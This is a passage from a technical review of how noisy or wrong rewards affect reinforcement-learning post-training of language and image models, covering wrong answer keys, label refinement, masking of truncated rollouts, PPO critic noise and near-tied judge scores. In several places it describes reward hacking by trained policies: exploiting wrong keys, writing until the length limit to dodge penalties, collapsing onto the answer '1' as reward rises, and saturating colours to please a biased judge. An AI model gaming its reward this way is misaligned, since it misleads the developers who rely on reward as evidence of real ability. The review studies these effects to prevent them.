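These percentages are not equivalent to the flip rates in the random-flip experiments. A 50% flip rate makes the reward uninformative, but if half of the keys are wrong, the other half still give correct rewards on every pass. Part of the drop in performance also comes from having fewer correct keys, so a 10% error rate would lower performance even if the wrong keys themselves had no effect.

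Training on wrong keys still improved the model's first attempts, but it reduced the range of problems the model could solve in several attempts. Researchers measure this range with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. The model trained on wrong keys beat the untrained model at k = 1 but fell up to 6.1 points below it at larger k. Correct keys raised pass@k throughout. The wrong keys were answers the model already favoured, so training concentrated probability on them and took it away from less common answers, some of which were right.

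Answers were also 5.2–23.9% shorter than after training on correct keys. On AIME, the average length fell from 1,343 tokens to 932. Zhu and Kang interpret this as a sign of weaker reasoning. The drop in accuracy supports their interpretation, although a model that goes straight to a familiar answer would also write less.

A policy can collect the reward from answer keys that stay wrong one question at a time, by giving the answers it already preferred. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, classifies these keys as errors that a policy cannot exploit. That is true in the sense that no single trick, such as including a keyword, earns the reward on every question.

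Keys made of random integers from 1 to 1,000 did much more harm, causing the collapse below the untrained model mentioned earlier. Most of these keys should be inactive, so the damage probably comes from the rare matches. When only one answer in a group of 16 is rewarded, it gets an advantage of √15, or about +3.87. The key has nothing to do with the question, so the rewarded answer is often a bad one, and the data contained no correct keys to counteract it. Yang and colleagues used strings that their model was very unlikely to write, and their model ended above its untrained score even with 90% of keys replaced.

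### Five algorithms and one blind spot

Zhu and Kang next tested whether a better algorithm could make up for bad keys. With half of the keys wrong, they compared plain GRPO with five variants:

- Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation
- TIS, which limits the weights used to correct for differences between the sampling and training software
- PGFC, or forward correction, which adjusts rewards for a known error rate
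- SAPO, which adapts the clipping
- DAPO, which raises the upper clip and drops groups with equal rewards

None of them beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all stayed 3.1–7.3 points below plain GRPO with correct keys. The first result doesn't rule out a method helping on one benchmark, but the accuracy curves also overlapped throughout training, and no variant did better on pass@k.

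The failure makes sense because none of the five methods uses information about which keys are wrong. Dropping groups with equal rewards, the only form of masking tested, removes the wrong keys that no rollout matches, which were already harmless. It keeps the active ones, because their groups contain both rewarded and unrewarded answers. Changes to clipping or normalisation alter the size of an update but still leave the wrong answer with a positive advantage. Forward correction used the true error rate, but it treats errors as equally likely on every question, when half of the questions had a key that was always wrong and the other half had one that was always right.

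### Human errors in database queries

Wrong keys made from a model's own mistakes are artificial, so Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes made by people. They used BIRD, a dataset for Text2SQL, which means turning a question in ordinary language into a database query. Each question comes with a query written by a human annotator, and the policy earns a reward of 1 if its query returns the same result as the annotator's.

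The researchers took 600 training questions at random. One researcher proposed corrections and a second checked them, and together they corrected 372 items, or 62%. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected version. They tested the models on BIRD questions that another group had already corrected, because errors in the test could have hidden the effect of the corrections.

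Every model did 5.7 to 12.1 points worse after training on the original annotations. Forward correction, set to the measured error rate of 62%, did not consistently help, and models trained with it remained 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on corrected data. For GPT-OSS-120B, one of the five models, it did significantly worse than plain GRPO on the same data.

This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because nobody chose these errors to match what a particular model tends to write. However, the errors had more chances to do harm than they would in a single pass over a large dataset, because training made ten passes over only 600 questions and so used each wrong query ten times.

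### Why some models tolerate bad rewards

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, argue that tolerance depends on whether a model can already do the task. They call this model-task alignment and measure it with pass@k before training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems and, separately, on SynLogic logic puzzles. The table shows some of the resulting scores, in percent. Problems in the Operation set define new mathematical operations, and both models could already solve many of them given several attempts.

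| Model and test | Untrained | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Incorrect rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |

Correct rewards helped in every row, while incorrect rewards helped only where the model was already capable, and even there recovered only part of the gain from correct rewards. An exception is a set of counterfactual problems that Wu and colleagues also class as well matched, where incorrect rewards lowered both models' scores.

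*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a rival explanation for the gains from spurious rewards, which is that Qwen had already seen the test questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers of the network that retrieve memorised answers, but it assumes part of its conclusion by treating every question that changes from wrong to right as leaked. Such contamination is real. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it completed 21.2% of the questions word for word. But it completed none of the Operation questions, and its score on these still more than doubled under incorrect rewards. It can't have learned the Operation answers from the rewards either, since it had trained on other puzzles. Training probably brought out an ability it already had.

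The effect of masking half of the feedback depends on ability in the same way. Wrong keys do the most damage through the answers they reward, so one defence is to ignore every rewarded answer and train only on the unrewarded ones. Wu and colleagues tested this mask with correct rewards. Qwen still reached 68.7% on MATH-500, against 71.0% without the mask, but it stayed at 1.5% on SynLogic, where unmasked training reached 42.6%. The mask removes feedback that a model needs most when it has to learn something new.

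*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) comes closer to Zhu and Kang's experiment, because it replaces correct keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen tolerated up to 70% wrong keys on maths and science but got worse from 50% on graph problems. Llama got worse from 50% on maths and science. Its training reward on maths rose almost identically at every error rate, which suggests Llama was memorising the keys, right or wrong.

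In most of these settings, test scores stayed close to the clean result with up to 30% wrong keys. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that no level is safe, because a loss as small as the 1.5 points at 10% could easily go unnoticed. The disagreement at 70% is harder to dismiss. Zhu and Kang's maths runs also used a Qwen model, which should be among the most tolerant of wrong keys on maths, so the losses in those runs are unlikely to be the worst case.

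### Replacing keys during training

Yang and colleagues propose online label refinement (OLR), a method for repairing wrong keys while the policy trains. It relies on a pattern they saw when half of the keys were wrong. Early in training, the policy's most common answer became more accurate on both correctly and wrongly keyed questions, and accuracy on the wrongly keyed ones fell behind only later. What the policy learned from correct keys evidently carried over to questions with wrong ones.

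They describe this as a contest between the right answer and the wrong key. On a wrongly keyed question, the log of the ratio between their probabilities changes at a rate proportional to

γ(1 − ρ)G_c − ρG_n

where ρ is the share of wrong keys, G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly keyed questions, and γ measures how much learning on the first kind helps with the second. The right answer gains ground as long as ρ is below γG_c / (γG_c + G_n). If the advantages are equally large and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third. The result also assumes that the right answer is more probable than the wrong key at the start.

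OLR leaves all keys unchanged for the first few passes through the data (five in the best-performing setting). It then replaces a question's key with the policy's most common answer if two conditions hold. The share of rollouts giving the most common answer must have been rising across passes with a slope above a threshold, and the current most common answer must be the one that has ranked first most often in the past. If either condition fails, OLR keeps the original key.

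The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems. The table gives the average score on six maths benchmarks. The model averaged 24.8 before this training.

| Wrong keys | Inactive, plain GRPO | Inactive, OLR | Active, plain GRPO | Active, OLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
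| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

OLR improved the score in every row, by an average of 3.6 points with inactive keys and 3.9 with active ones. The individual gains are erratic (with active keys, 5.8 points at 10%, 1.7 at 30% and 6.4 at 50%), so no single figure deserves much weight. The table has no run with entirely correct keys, so it is impossible to tell how much of the damage OLR repaired.

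OLR clearly outperformed masking. Small-loss selection, a standard method for training image classifiers on noisy labels, keeps only the examples with the lowest loss, on the theory that correct labels are easier to fit. With half of the keys wrong and active, small-loss selection lowered the average to 18.1, below the untrained model. In GRPO, a small loss often means that all answers in the group were right or all were wrong, so the mask kept the groups that provided the least training signal. Dropping examples at random gave 34.8, about the same as plain GRPO.

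### Does relabelling answer the objection?

Unlike the five algorithms that Zhu and Kang tested, OLR searches for evidence about individual keys. But its success does not carry over to Zhu and Kang's wrong keys, because the two teams made their errors differently.

Yang and colleagues made active wrong keys during training by replacing correct keys with wrong answers that the current policy had just written. Such an answer was not necessarily the policy's most common one, so the most common answer could still be right. Zhu and Kang took their wrong keys from the set that Shao and colleagues had built from the untrained model's most common answers. On those questions, the assumption that the right answer starts out more probable is false by construction, and OLR's first candidate for a replacement would be the wrong key itself.

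The right answer could still overtake the wrong one later with help from correctly keyed questions, but there are none when every key is wrong. It would then have to stay ahead long enough to outweigh its earlier record. Zhu and Kang's maths runs lasted three passes through the data, so OLR with its usual waiting period would never have started.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) gives another reason to treat the two kinds of noise differently. It compares keys voted by the current policy with keys voted by the frozen base model, 20 steps into training. The current policy's keys were right on 35% of questions and the frozen model's on 33%. Yet the current policy's keys preserved 98% of the update's component in the direction of training on true keys, while the frozen model's preserved only 63%. These keys came from voting, whereas the OLR experiments used deliberate errors, but the result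 shows that two sets of keys with nearly the same error rate can have quite different effects.

To test OLR, Yang and colleagues trained only on maths problems whose answer keys they had corrupted themselves. BIRD would be a fairer test. People made its annotation errors, so a model's most common query may well be right where the annotation is wrong, and ten passes over the data leave time for relabelling.

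Relabelling is also risky because both of OLR's conditions measure the policy's confidence, not whether it is right. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on its own majority votes, without any keys, and came to answer "1" to nearly every question. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, the share of questions whose answer really was 1. An answer that spreads this way is increasingly common and consistent over time, so it could satisfy OLR's conditions, although the original keys that OLR keeps would limit its spread.

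*DE-Venus* (2026), a training framework, includes a stricter version of OLR that replaces the current key only if the new answer passes fixed reliability thresholds and beats the key by a set margin. This guards against hasty replacements, but it can't detect a wrong key that is already the policy's most common answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* instead masks the tokens of the final answer from the update, so that a majority vote can reinforce the reasoning without directly reinforcing the answer. This prevented the collapse onto "1".

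## Answers cut off at the length limit

Developers cap the length of rollouts because long ones take a lot of compute to sample. When a maths answer reaches the cap, generation stops mid-sentence, and the verifier finds no final answer and scores the rollout as a failure. If the reasoning was sound, and it may have been only a few hundred tokens from the end, that score is a false negative. The error is persistent because it affects long answers every time.

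The length limit can cut off a large share of rollouts. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter maths model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which cut off about 40% of rollouts at the start of training. In *PAEC* (2026), a limit of 3,072 tokens cut off about 10%.

Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, three finish with the right answer, three finish with a wrong one, and two hit the length limit on their way to the right answer. A perfect scorer would reward five and give the two unfinished rollouts an advantage of +0.77. The real verifier rewards only the three that finished with the right answer, so the unfinished rollouts get −0.77, and the update makes their sound reasoning less likely.

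Some unfinished rollouts don't deserve a higher reward, such as those that repeat themselves endlessly. *Tricks or Traps? Part I* (2025) also found that some weaker models reached the right answer and then kept generating text up to the limit, and the verifier still rewarded them. Whether penalising a cut-off answer is a scoring error depends on how people will use the model. If it will run under the same limit, running out of space before answering is a real failure.

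### DAPO's mask and length penalty

In *DAPO*, Yu and colleagues first gave a reward of +1 to right answers and −1 to all others, including truncated ones. They suspected that penalising truncated answers confused the policy about which reasoning was valid, so they masked every truncated rollout, which they call overlong filtering. They plotted accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems and the policy's entropy with and without the filter, and concluded that it made training much more stable and the model more accurate.

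They then added their other techniques one at a time to the training of Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows the AIME score, in percent, after each addition.

| Technique added | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 30 |
| Overlong filtering | 36 |
| Higher upper clip | 38 |
| Soft overlong punishment | 41 |
| Equal weight for every token | 42 |
| Dropping groups that are all right or all wrong | 50 |

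The mask accounts for six points, the second-largest gain in the table. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so six points is about two problems. The gains might also differ if the techniques were added in a different order.

Soft overlong punishment replaces the sudden failure at the limit with a gradual penalty. The policy may write up to 20,480 tokens. Up to 16,384 tokens there is no penalty, and over the remaining 4,096 the penalty grows in a straight line:

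length penalty = (16,384 − length) / 4,096

The training software adds this penalty to the reward for correctness, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and one that ends exactly at the limit earns 0. Long answers can still finish and be graded properly, but the penalty encourages the policy to write shorter ones.

The penalty can be too strong. Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) used it in *Gazal-R1* to train a 32-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice medical questions. The average answer shrank from about 1,428 tokens to 245 before recovering to 465, and some of the short answers were badly written or appeared to contain made-up claims. Starting the penalty at a half or a quarter of the maximum length gave nearly the same final length.

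GRPO's normalisation may explain part of this. If all eight answers in a group are right and only one is long enough to be penalised, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 0.5 or 0.01. The full DAPO recipe avoids this case by dropping groups in which every answer is right. Adly and colleagues switched to a reward that favours short right answers and long wrong ones, added a penalty for repetition, and masked truncated rollouts. They did not test the mask separately.

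### Later tests of the mask

*Part I* tested the mask on Qwen3-8B and its base version at several length limits. The mask clearly improved accuracy at 8K tokens, but most of the benefit disappeared at 20K. The difference seems to come from the kind of answers that were cut off. Many of those cut off at 8K were ordinary reasoning that needed more tokens, so the mask removed mistaken penalties. The penalties it removed at 20K were largely deserved, because most of the truncated answers were repetitive or endless.

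Models trained with the mask wrote longer answers than unmasked models at the 20K limit, but shorter ones at 8K. In the instruction-tuned model, endless repetition made up a growing share of truncated answers during unmasked training, while the mask kept that share low. A low share doesn't necessarily mean that fewer answers repeated endlessly, because the share also depends on how many answers the limit cut off.

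The study's own recipe, Lite PPO, omits the mask and outperformed DAPO. It also omits several of DAPO's other techniques, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the mask's effect.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found a similar pattern while training a 7-billion-parameter model in stages with rising length limits. Masking helped at the 8K limit, but training went better without it at 32K.

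The Skywork team got a less favourable result even at 8K. They began with the observation that, if truncated answers earn nothing, the average reward on a prompt is a product:

average reward = P(finish) × accuracy of finished answers

A policy can raise its reward by finishing more answers within the length limit or by making its finished answers better. In the team's unmasked run, the reward rose over the first 100 steps mainly because the policy finished more often. Accuracy among finished answers fell sharply in that period and then rose slowly. Some of the fall may come from selection, because the policy began to finish answers to hard problems that had previously hit the limit, and many of those answers were wrong.

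The team wanted the policy to improve its answers instead of merely shortening them, so they compared three treatments of truncated rollouts on a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

- no mask
- a mask applied after computing the advantages, so that truncated rollouts still lower the group's mean
- a mask applied before, so that the mean and standard deviation come from finished rollouts alone

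With the mask applied before, accuracy among finished answers rose as intended, but truncation also rose steadily and overall accuracy fell. With the mask applied after, the results were between these and the results with no mask. All three models were equally accurate on AIME 2024 when tested with 32K tokens, enough to avoid most truncation.

In the main Skywork run, the penalty for unfinished answers, a supposedly noisy reward, taught the model to be concise. Training with an 8K-token limit and no mask cut the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 at comparable accuracy, and the model learned to write longer answers again when the limit rose. Masking the penalty did not improve accuracy. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* therefore leaves the mask out of its final recipe.

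### Why a masked policy can stop finishing

In the group of eight, the pressure to finish comes from including the cut-off answers when calculating advantages. Without a mask, the three right answers get +1.29 each, and the three wrong answers and two cut-off answers get −0.77 each. If the cut-off answers are masked after this calculation, the advantages of the six finished answers add up to +1.55, so on balance the update favours finishing. If they are masked before it, the three right answers get +1 each and the three wrong answers get −1 each. These add up to zero, so the update doesn't favour finishing in itself.

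The same problem arises in PPO, where a critic replaces the group mean. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to treat truncated rollouts: keeping them in all training, removing them only from updates to the policy (the "actor"), or removing them from updates to both the actor and the critic, which the paper calls joint filtering.

Take a single prompt. Let C be the event that a rollout finishes and R its reward. A critic trained on all rollouts learns to predict E[R], the average reward. One trained only on finished rollouts predicts E[R | C], the average among those that finish. If V is the critic's prediction, the masked actor's average update over finished rollouts is

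E[(R − V) ∇ log π | C] = E[R ∇ log π | C] − V × E[∇ log π | C]

The last factor equals ∇ log P(C), the direction that makes finishing more likely. Now compare this update with the gradient of the average reward among finished rollouts. That average is a fraction with P(C) in the denominator, so the quotient rule gives

∇E[R | C] = E[R ∇ log π | C] − E[R | C] × ∇ log P(C)

With joint filtering, V is E[R | C], and the two right-hand sides are identical. The policy therefore maximises its expected reward on the answers it finishes, however few there are.

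If only the actor's updates leave out truncated rollouts, V is E[R], and the update gains an extra term:

(E[R | C] − E[R]) × ∇ log P(C)

When finished rollouts score better than average, this term pushes the policy towards finishing. Truncated rollouts are absent from the actor's loss, but they lower the critic's prediction, so finished rollouts score higher relative to it.

Two hypothetical policies show how far the objectives can diverge. Each writes 100 answers to the same question, and only correct answers earn a reward.

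| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Finished answers | 90 | 10 |
| Right answers | 45 | 8 |
| Average reward among finished answers | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Average reward over all answers | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Sum of finished answers' advantages, joint filtering | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of finished answers' advantages, actor-only filtering | +4.5 | +7.2 |

Joint filtering ranks policy B above policy A, although A solves the problem more than five times as often. Policy B might stop only when it finds an easy route to the answer and otherwise keep writing until it reaches the limit. Finished wrong answers get a negative advantage and truncated answers get none, so a policy can improve its score by writing until the limit instead of finishing with a wrong answer. The share of truncated answers can approach 100% while the reward among the few finished ones keeps rising.

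Actor-only filtering weakens the pressure to finish but does not remove it. If every truncated answer gets the same reward, filtering multiplies this pressure by the truncation rate, 1 − P(C), relative to the part of the update that improves finished answers. The pressure is therefore 40% of its unmasked strength when 40% of answers are truncated, and 5% when 5% are.

Zhou and colleagues derive their result for whole responses, assuming a perfectly accurate critic and no clipping. In practice, PPO gives each token its own advantage, so the result may not hold exactly. Their experiments still show the predicted pattern. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 open-ended programming problems in the style of FrontierCS, a benchmark that grades solutions on a continuous scale. Each batch contained 512 rollouts of up to 32,768 tokens, and they trained the critic alone for 30 steps before updating the policy.

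With joint filtering, the reward among finished rollouts rose while the share of truncated rollouts approached 100%, so the overall reward stayed low. Without filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Actor-only filtering gave the highest overall reward and the most stable run of the three, but truncation still spiked and the reward dropped near step 160.

The actor-only mask did less well in maths training. Joint filtering again increased truncation and reduced accuracy. The actor-only run at first matched the unfiltered one but later collapsed. Its best AIME 2024 score was 60.73%, compared with 64.06% for plain PPO.

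### Agents that run out of time

An agent, a model that works through a task by using tools over many turns, may fail to finish because it runs out of tokens or turns, a command times out, or a server it needs goes down. The same derivation shows that the effect of masking these runs depends on why they ended. If outages end 10% of runs whatever the agent does, P(C) stays at 0.9 and the agent can't exploit the mask. But if runs end because the agent writes slow code or repeats the same search, masking them removes any penalty for that behaviour.

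*Let It Flow* (2025) deals with broken environments before training starts. Its training set for software agents excludes tasks whose tests do not match their instructions and tasks that depend on unstable outside services, such as those that limit the rate of requests or block addresses. Because these exclusions do not depend on what the policy writes during training, the policy cannot escape a penalty by causing a failure. However, it never trains on the excluded tasks.

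*Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead masks individual runs that exceed the turn limit, exceed the length limit or give no final answer. This is meant to stabilise training without discouraging long explorations, and it takes almost no extra computation because it needs no replacement runs. But the paper also says that overlong outputs usually come from repetition, which the agent could learn to avoid if it were penalised.

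In software engineering, masking unfinished runs has produced opposite results. According to *SWE-Master* (2026), the earlier DeepSWE project recommended masking the loss of runs that hit a context, time or turn limit and giving them zero reward. When the SWE-Master team tried this, the reward declined continuously and training collapsed. Changing the reward for these runs instead led to longer reasoning and slightly slower but stable training.

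The team attribute the difference to the starting point, because their model had already learned from many long examples, whereas DeepSWE trained from scratch on simpler tasks. They may be right, but the projects differed in both model and data, so comparing them cannot establish the cause. Weak pressure to finish is another possible explanation. If the zero rewards still count in the baseline, DeepSWE's mask resembles actor-only filtering, which also failed in the maths run.

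### Noise that reaches the critic

Training the critic on truncated rollouts also exposes it to their noisy rewards. Zhou and colleagues argue that this noise can destabilise PPO because its size varies between prompts. Some prompts produce nearly the same score every time, while others produce anything from failure to an excellent solution.

The critic learns by minimising ½(V − R)², half the squared difference between its prediction and the reward. Consider only its final layer, which multiplies a vector of features h by a set of weights. The gradient for one rollout is (V − R)h, and its average squared size is

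‖h‖² × [ (V − E[R])² + Var(R) ]

The first term in the brackets is the critic's actual error, which shrinks as it learns. The second is the variance of the reward, which remains even when the critic's prediction is perfect.

Suppose the critic is wrong by 0.1 on two prompts, and the reward's standard deviation is 0.1 on the first and 0.3 on the second. The bracket, which adds the critic's squared error to the reward's variance, is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 for the first prompt and 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 for the second, a ratio of five. Once the critic predicts both averages correctly, the ratio rises to nine. The noise cancels on average, but in a batch of limited size the second prompt can still dominate the update.

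The proposed remedy divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation σ of its rewards. This turns the bracket into

(V − E[R])² / σ² + 1

so the noise contributes equally on every prompt. In the example, the values become 2 and 1.11, and both approach 1 as the critic improves. The best prediction for each prompt is still its average reward, because multiplying a loss by a positive number does not move its minimum. A floor on σ prevents prompts with identical rewards from getting unlimited weight.

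Zhou and colleagues estimate σ from the same rollouts that train the critic, which can bias the weights. They checked the method on 512 programming responses at each of three points in training. Without the weights, prompts with more variable rewards tended to produce larger gradients, and the weights largely removed this pattern. The results on maths were less consistent.

Some very large gradients remained, so they also changed how the critic handles them. PPO implementations often clip the gradient, which means shrinking the whole vector when its length exceeds a limit c. One extreme rollout in a batch of 512 can therefore shrink the contribution of the other 511. If the batch is split into four mini-batches of 128, each with its own clipping and update, the extreme rollout affects only its own mini-batch. With the critic's parameters held fixed, replacing one rollout out of B can change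 the average clipped gradient by at most

2cm / B

where m is the mini-batch size. Going from 512 to 128 cuts this bound from 2c to c/2. The price is that each mini-batch averages over fewer rollouts, so the variance of its gradient is four times as large.

When Zhou and colleagues trained without the weights, performance dropped but recovered if the critic used a single batch, whereas splitting the batch into four caused a lasting collapse. With the weights, training stayed stable in both cases.

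EasyPPO combines the weights and the four mini-batches with actor-only filtering. The table gives each method's best validation score on a scale of 0 to 100. Search-R1 is a set of questions that the model answers by searching over several turns.

| Method | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO with actor-only filtering | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
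| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

EasyPPO improved on PPO by a relative 14.89%, 2.28% and 9.47%, or 1.92, 1.46 and 3.74 points in absolute terms. The AIME gain is equivalent to less than half a problem. The main comparison has only one run per method and task, so differences this small could be due to chance.

These scores understate the difference in stability, because a best score does not reflect any later collapse. On Search-R1, both PPO and the actor-only version eventually fell to nearly zero, while EasyPPO did not. Zhou and colleagues also ran EasyPPO and the actor-only version three times each on FrontierCS. Two of the actor-only runs collapsed and none of the EasyPPO runs did. This is encouraging, but three runs per method are too few to estimate how often either one fails.

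All the tests of the weights and mini-batches used the actor-only mask. Zhou and colleagues did not report a run that combined the stabilised critic with an unmasked actor, so it is unclear whether the mask still helps once the critic is stable. This matters because adding the mask alone to PPO lowered the best AIME score by more than three points.

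## Groups whose scores barely differ

EasyPPO divides by a standard deviation so that noisy prompts cannot dominate the critic's updates, but GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can magnify noise. Suppose a judge scores four images for one prompt at 0.95, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.97, and four for another prompt at 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The standard deviations are 0.007 and 0.212, and after the division both groups have advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update favours the best image over the worst as strongly in the first group, where they differ by 0.02, as in the second, where they differ by 0.6.

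This happens because normalisation fixes the overall size of the advantages. Their squares add up to the number of rollouts in the group, unless all the scores are equal. Suppose the judge's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.01. If the true quality of the images varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, errors make up 0.25% of the variance in the scores. If true quality varies by only 0.005, errors make up 80% of the variance, but the advantages are just as large. Adding a small constant to the denominator doesn't help much, because a constant such as 0.0001 hardly changes a standard deviation of 0.007.

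Right-or-wrong rewards avoid this problem, because the smallest nonzero standard deviation in a group of eight is 0.331. Judges and reward models give graded scores, which are often nearly tied once the policy handles a prompt well.

Systematic errors are worse than random ones in these groups. If a judge scores images with saturated colours 0.005 too high, this hardly matters while some images follow the prompt and others don't. Once all of them follow it, colour may explain most of the difference in scores, and the policy then learns to saturate its images.

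### Filtering image edits

In *UniWorld-V2*, Li, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to edit pictures according to written instructions. Their training method, Edit-R1, uses a vision-language judge that receives the original picture, the edited one and the instruction, and rates the edit from 0 to 5. Edit-R1 averages the six possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, and divides by 5, rather than using the rating the judge writes. If the judge assigns 90% to "5" and 10% to "4", the score is 0.98.

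Scores averaged over the digits agreed with human preferences on 74.7% of image pairs, compared with 60.8% for written scores. But written scores would often be identical across a group of good edits, and the group would then have no effect on training. Averaging turns those ties into small differences, which normalisation can magnify.

The editing models start from random noise and follow a velocity, predicted by a network, that carries the noise towards a finished picture. Edit-R1 trains them with a method called DiffusionNFT, which mixes each sampled picture with noise, computes the true velocity v between the two, and minimises

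r ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) ‖v⁻ − v‖²

Here r is a weight between 0 and 1 based on the picture's score. In the setting that Li and colleagues used, v⁺ is the network's current prediction, and v⁻ is the same prediction reflected about the old network's. A high r pulls the network towards producing the picture, and a low r pushes it away. At the first update the gradient is proportional to 2r − 1, which takes the place of the advantage:

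2r − 1 = (score − group mean) / Z, clipped to lie between −1 and 1

Edit-R1 drops a group if its mean score is above 0.9 and its spread is below 0.05. Li and colleagues give the example of an instruction to change a car to red, where the policy usually succeeds and the remaining differences in score are mostly noise. The filter keeps groups with a small spread and a low mean, although noise in the judge's scores could mislead training on those groups too.

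The paper's text describes 0.05 as a limit on the variance, but the section's heading refers to the standard deviation. A limit of 0.05 on the standard deviation drops only groups whose scores are nearly tied, while the same limit on the variance can also drop groups with one clearly different score. For example, if eleven edits score 1 and the twelfth scores 0.3, the variance is 0.037 and the standard deviation is 0.19, so the variance limit would drop the group and the standard deviation limit would keep it.

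The choice of the divisor Z matters more. The explanation of the filter is based on dividing by the group's own standard deviation, but the formula gives the global standard deviation of the rewards as an example of Z. If the scores in a whole batch have a standard deviation of 0.2, a picture scoring 0.01 above its group's mean gets a value of 0.05. Dividing by the group's own 0.007 would give it 1.41, which the clip reduces to 1. With a global divisor, near-tied groups already have little influence, so the filter has much less to remove, at least until most groups in the batch score almost equally well.

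The measured benefit is small. The table shows how Qwen-Image-Edit scored on GEdit-Bench, an image-editing test, as Li and colleagues added each component to its training.

| Setting | GEdit-Bench | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.54 | – |
| DiffusionNFT with a 7-billion-parameter judge | 7.66 | +0.12 |
| 32-billion-parameter judge instead | 7.74 | +0.08 |
| Group filter added | 7.76 | +0.02 |

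The filter accounts for about a tenth of the total gain. With only one score per setting, a difference of 0.02 could easily be chance. (The accompanying text gives 7.72 as the score before filtering, which would make the gain 0.04.) The ablation also compares only final scores, so it does not test the claim that the filter stabilises training.

The filter might have mattered more with a weaker judge. Li and colleagues tested it with a 32-billion-parameter judge, which kept the variance of the rewards high throughout training and so may have prevented many of the near-ties that the filter was meant to remove. With judges of 3 and 7 billion parameters, the variance collapsed early in training, and the policy trained with the 3-billion-parameter judge produced edits that strayed from the original picture.

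### Shrinking small differences

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, keep near-tied groups but reduce their influence. Their example uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches its caption. Scores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 give the same advantages as scores of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369, although the gaps in the second group are a tenth as large and may be noise.

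*Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP to score pictures against captions that gave the correct number of objects, half that number or double it. The average scores were 35.2, 31.0 and 31.7, on a scale a hundred times larger than the one in the example. On the example's scale, a wrong number lowered the score by about 0.035 to 0.042, which is roughly 35 to 42 times the gap of 0.001.

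The obvious remedy is to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation. The best image in the first of the two CLIP groups then gets an advantage of 0.015 and the best in the second 0.0015. Sun and colleagues go further and raise the difference from the mean to a power:

A = sign(r − mean) × |r − mean|^(1 + γ)

With γ = 1, the tenfold ratio between the two advantages becomes hundredfold. Training then divides all advantages by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch, which keeps the size of the updates steady but doesn't restore the influence of near-tied groups.

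The formula comes from treating each update as a trade-off between reward and a penalty for changing the policy. For an output with current probability π and advantage A, a change δ in its probability contributes Aδ to the reward. The usual penalty is proportional to δ²/π, which makes the best change proportional to πA. Sun and colleagues divide the penalty by |A|^γ, which reduces it for outputs with large advantages and makes the best change proportional to π × sign(A) × |A|^(1 + γ).

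This derivation shows which cost function leads to the formula, but not that this function suits the judge's errors. Sun and colleagues chose a power of |A| for simplicity and assumed that large advantages are more trustworthy. If the judge makes occasional large errors instead of many small ones, the formula gives those errors extra weight.

The new method scored higher than DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for image models, on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions. The scores were 0.53 against 0.51 with the small Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 0.67 against 0.54 with the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1 Dev. DanceGRPO also tended to exaggerate contrast and stylise images too heavily, as one would expect if it magnified small biases in the reward model. But the two methods differ in both the divisor and the exponent, so the comparison can't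 show how much the exponent adds.

### A filter that seemed to matter more

Luo and colleagues found a much larger benefit from filtering. Their method, Mask-GRPO, trains Show-o, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that starts with a picture of only blank tokens and fills in the ones it is most confident about. The "mask" in the name refers to these blanks, not to masking rewards.

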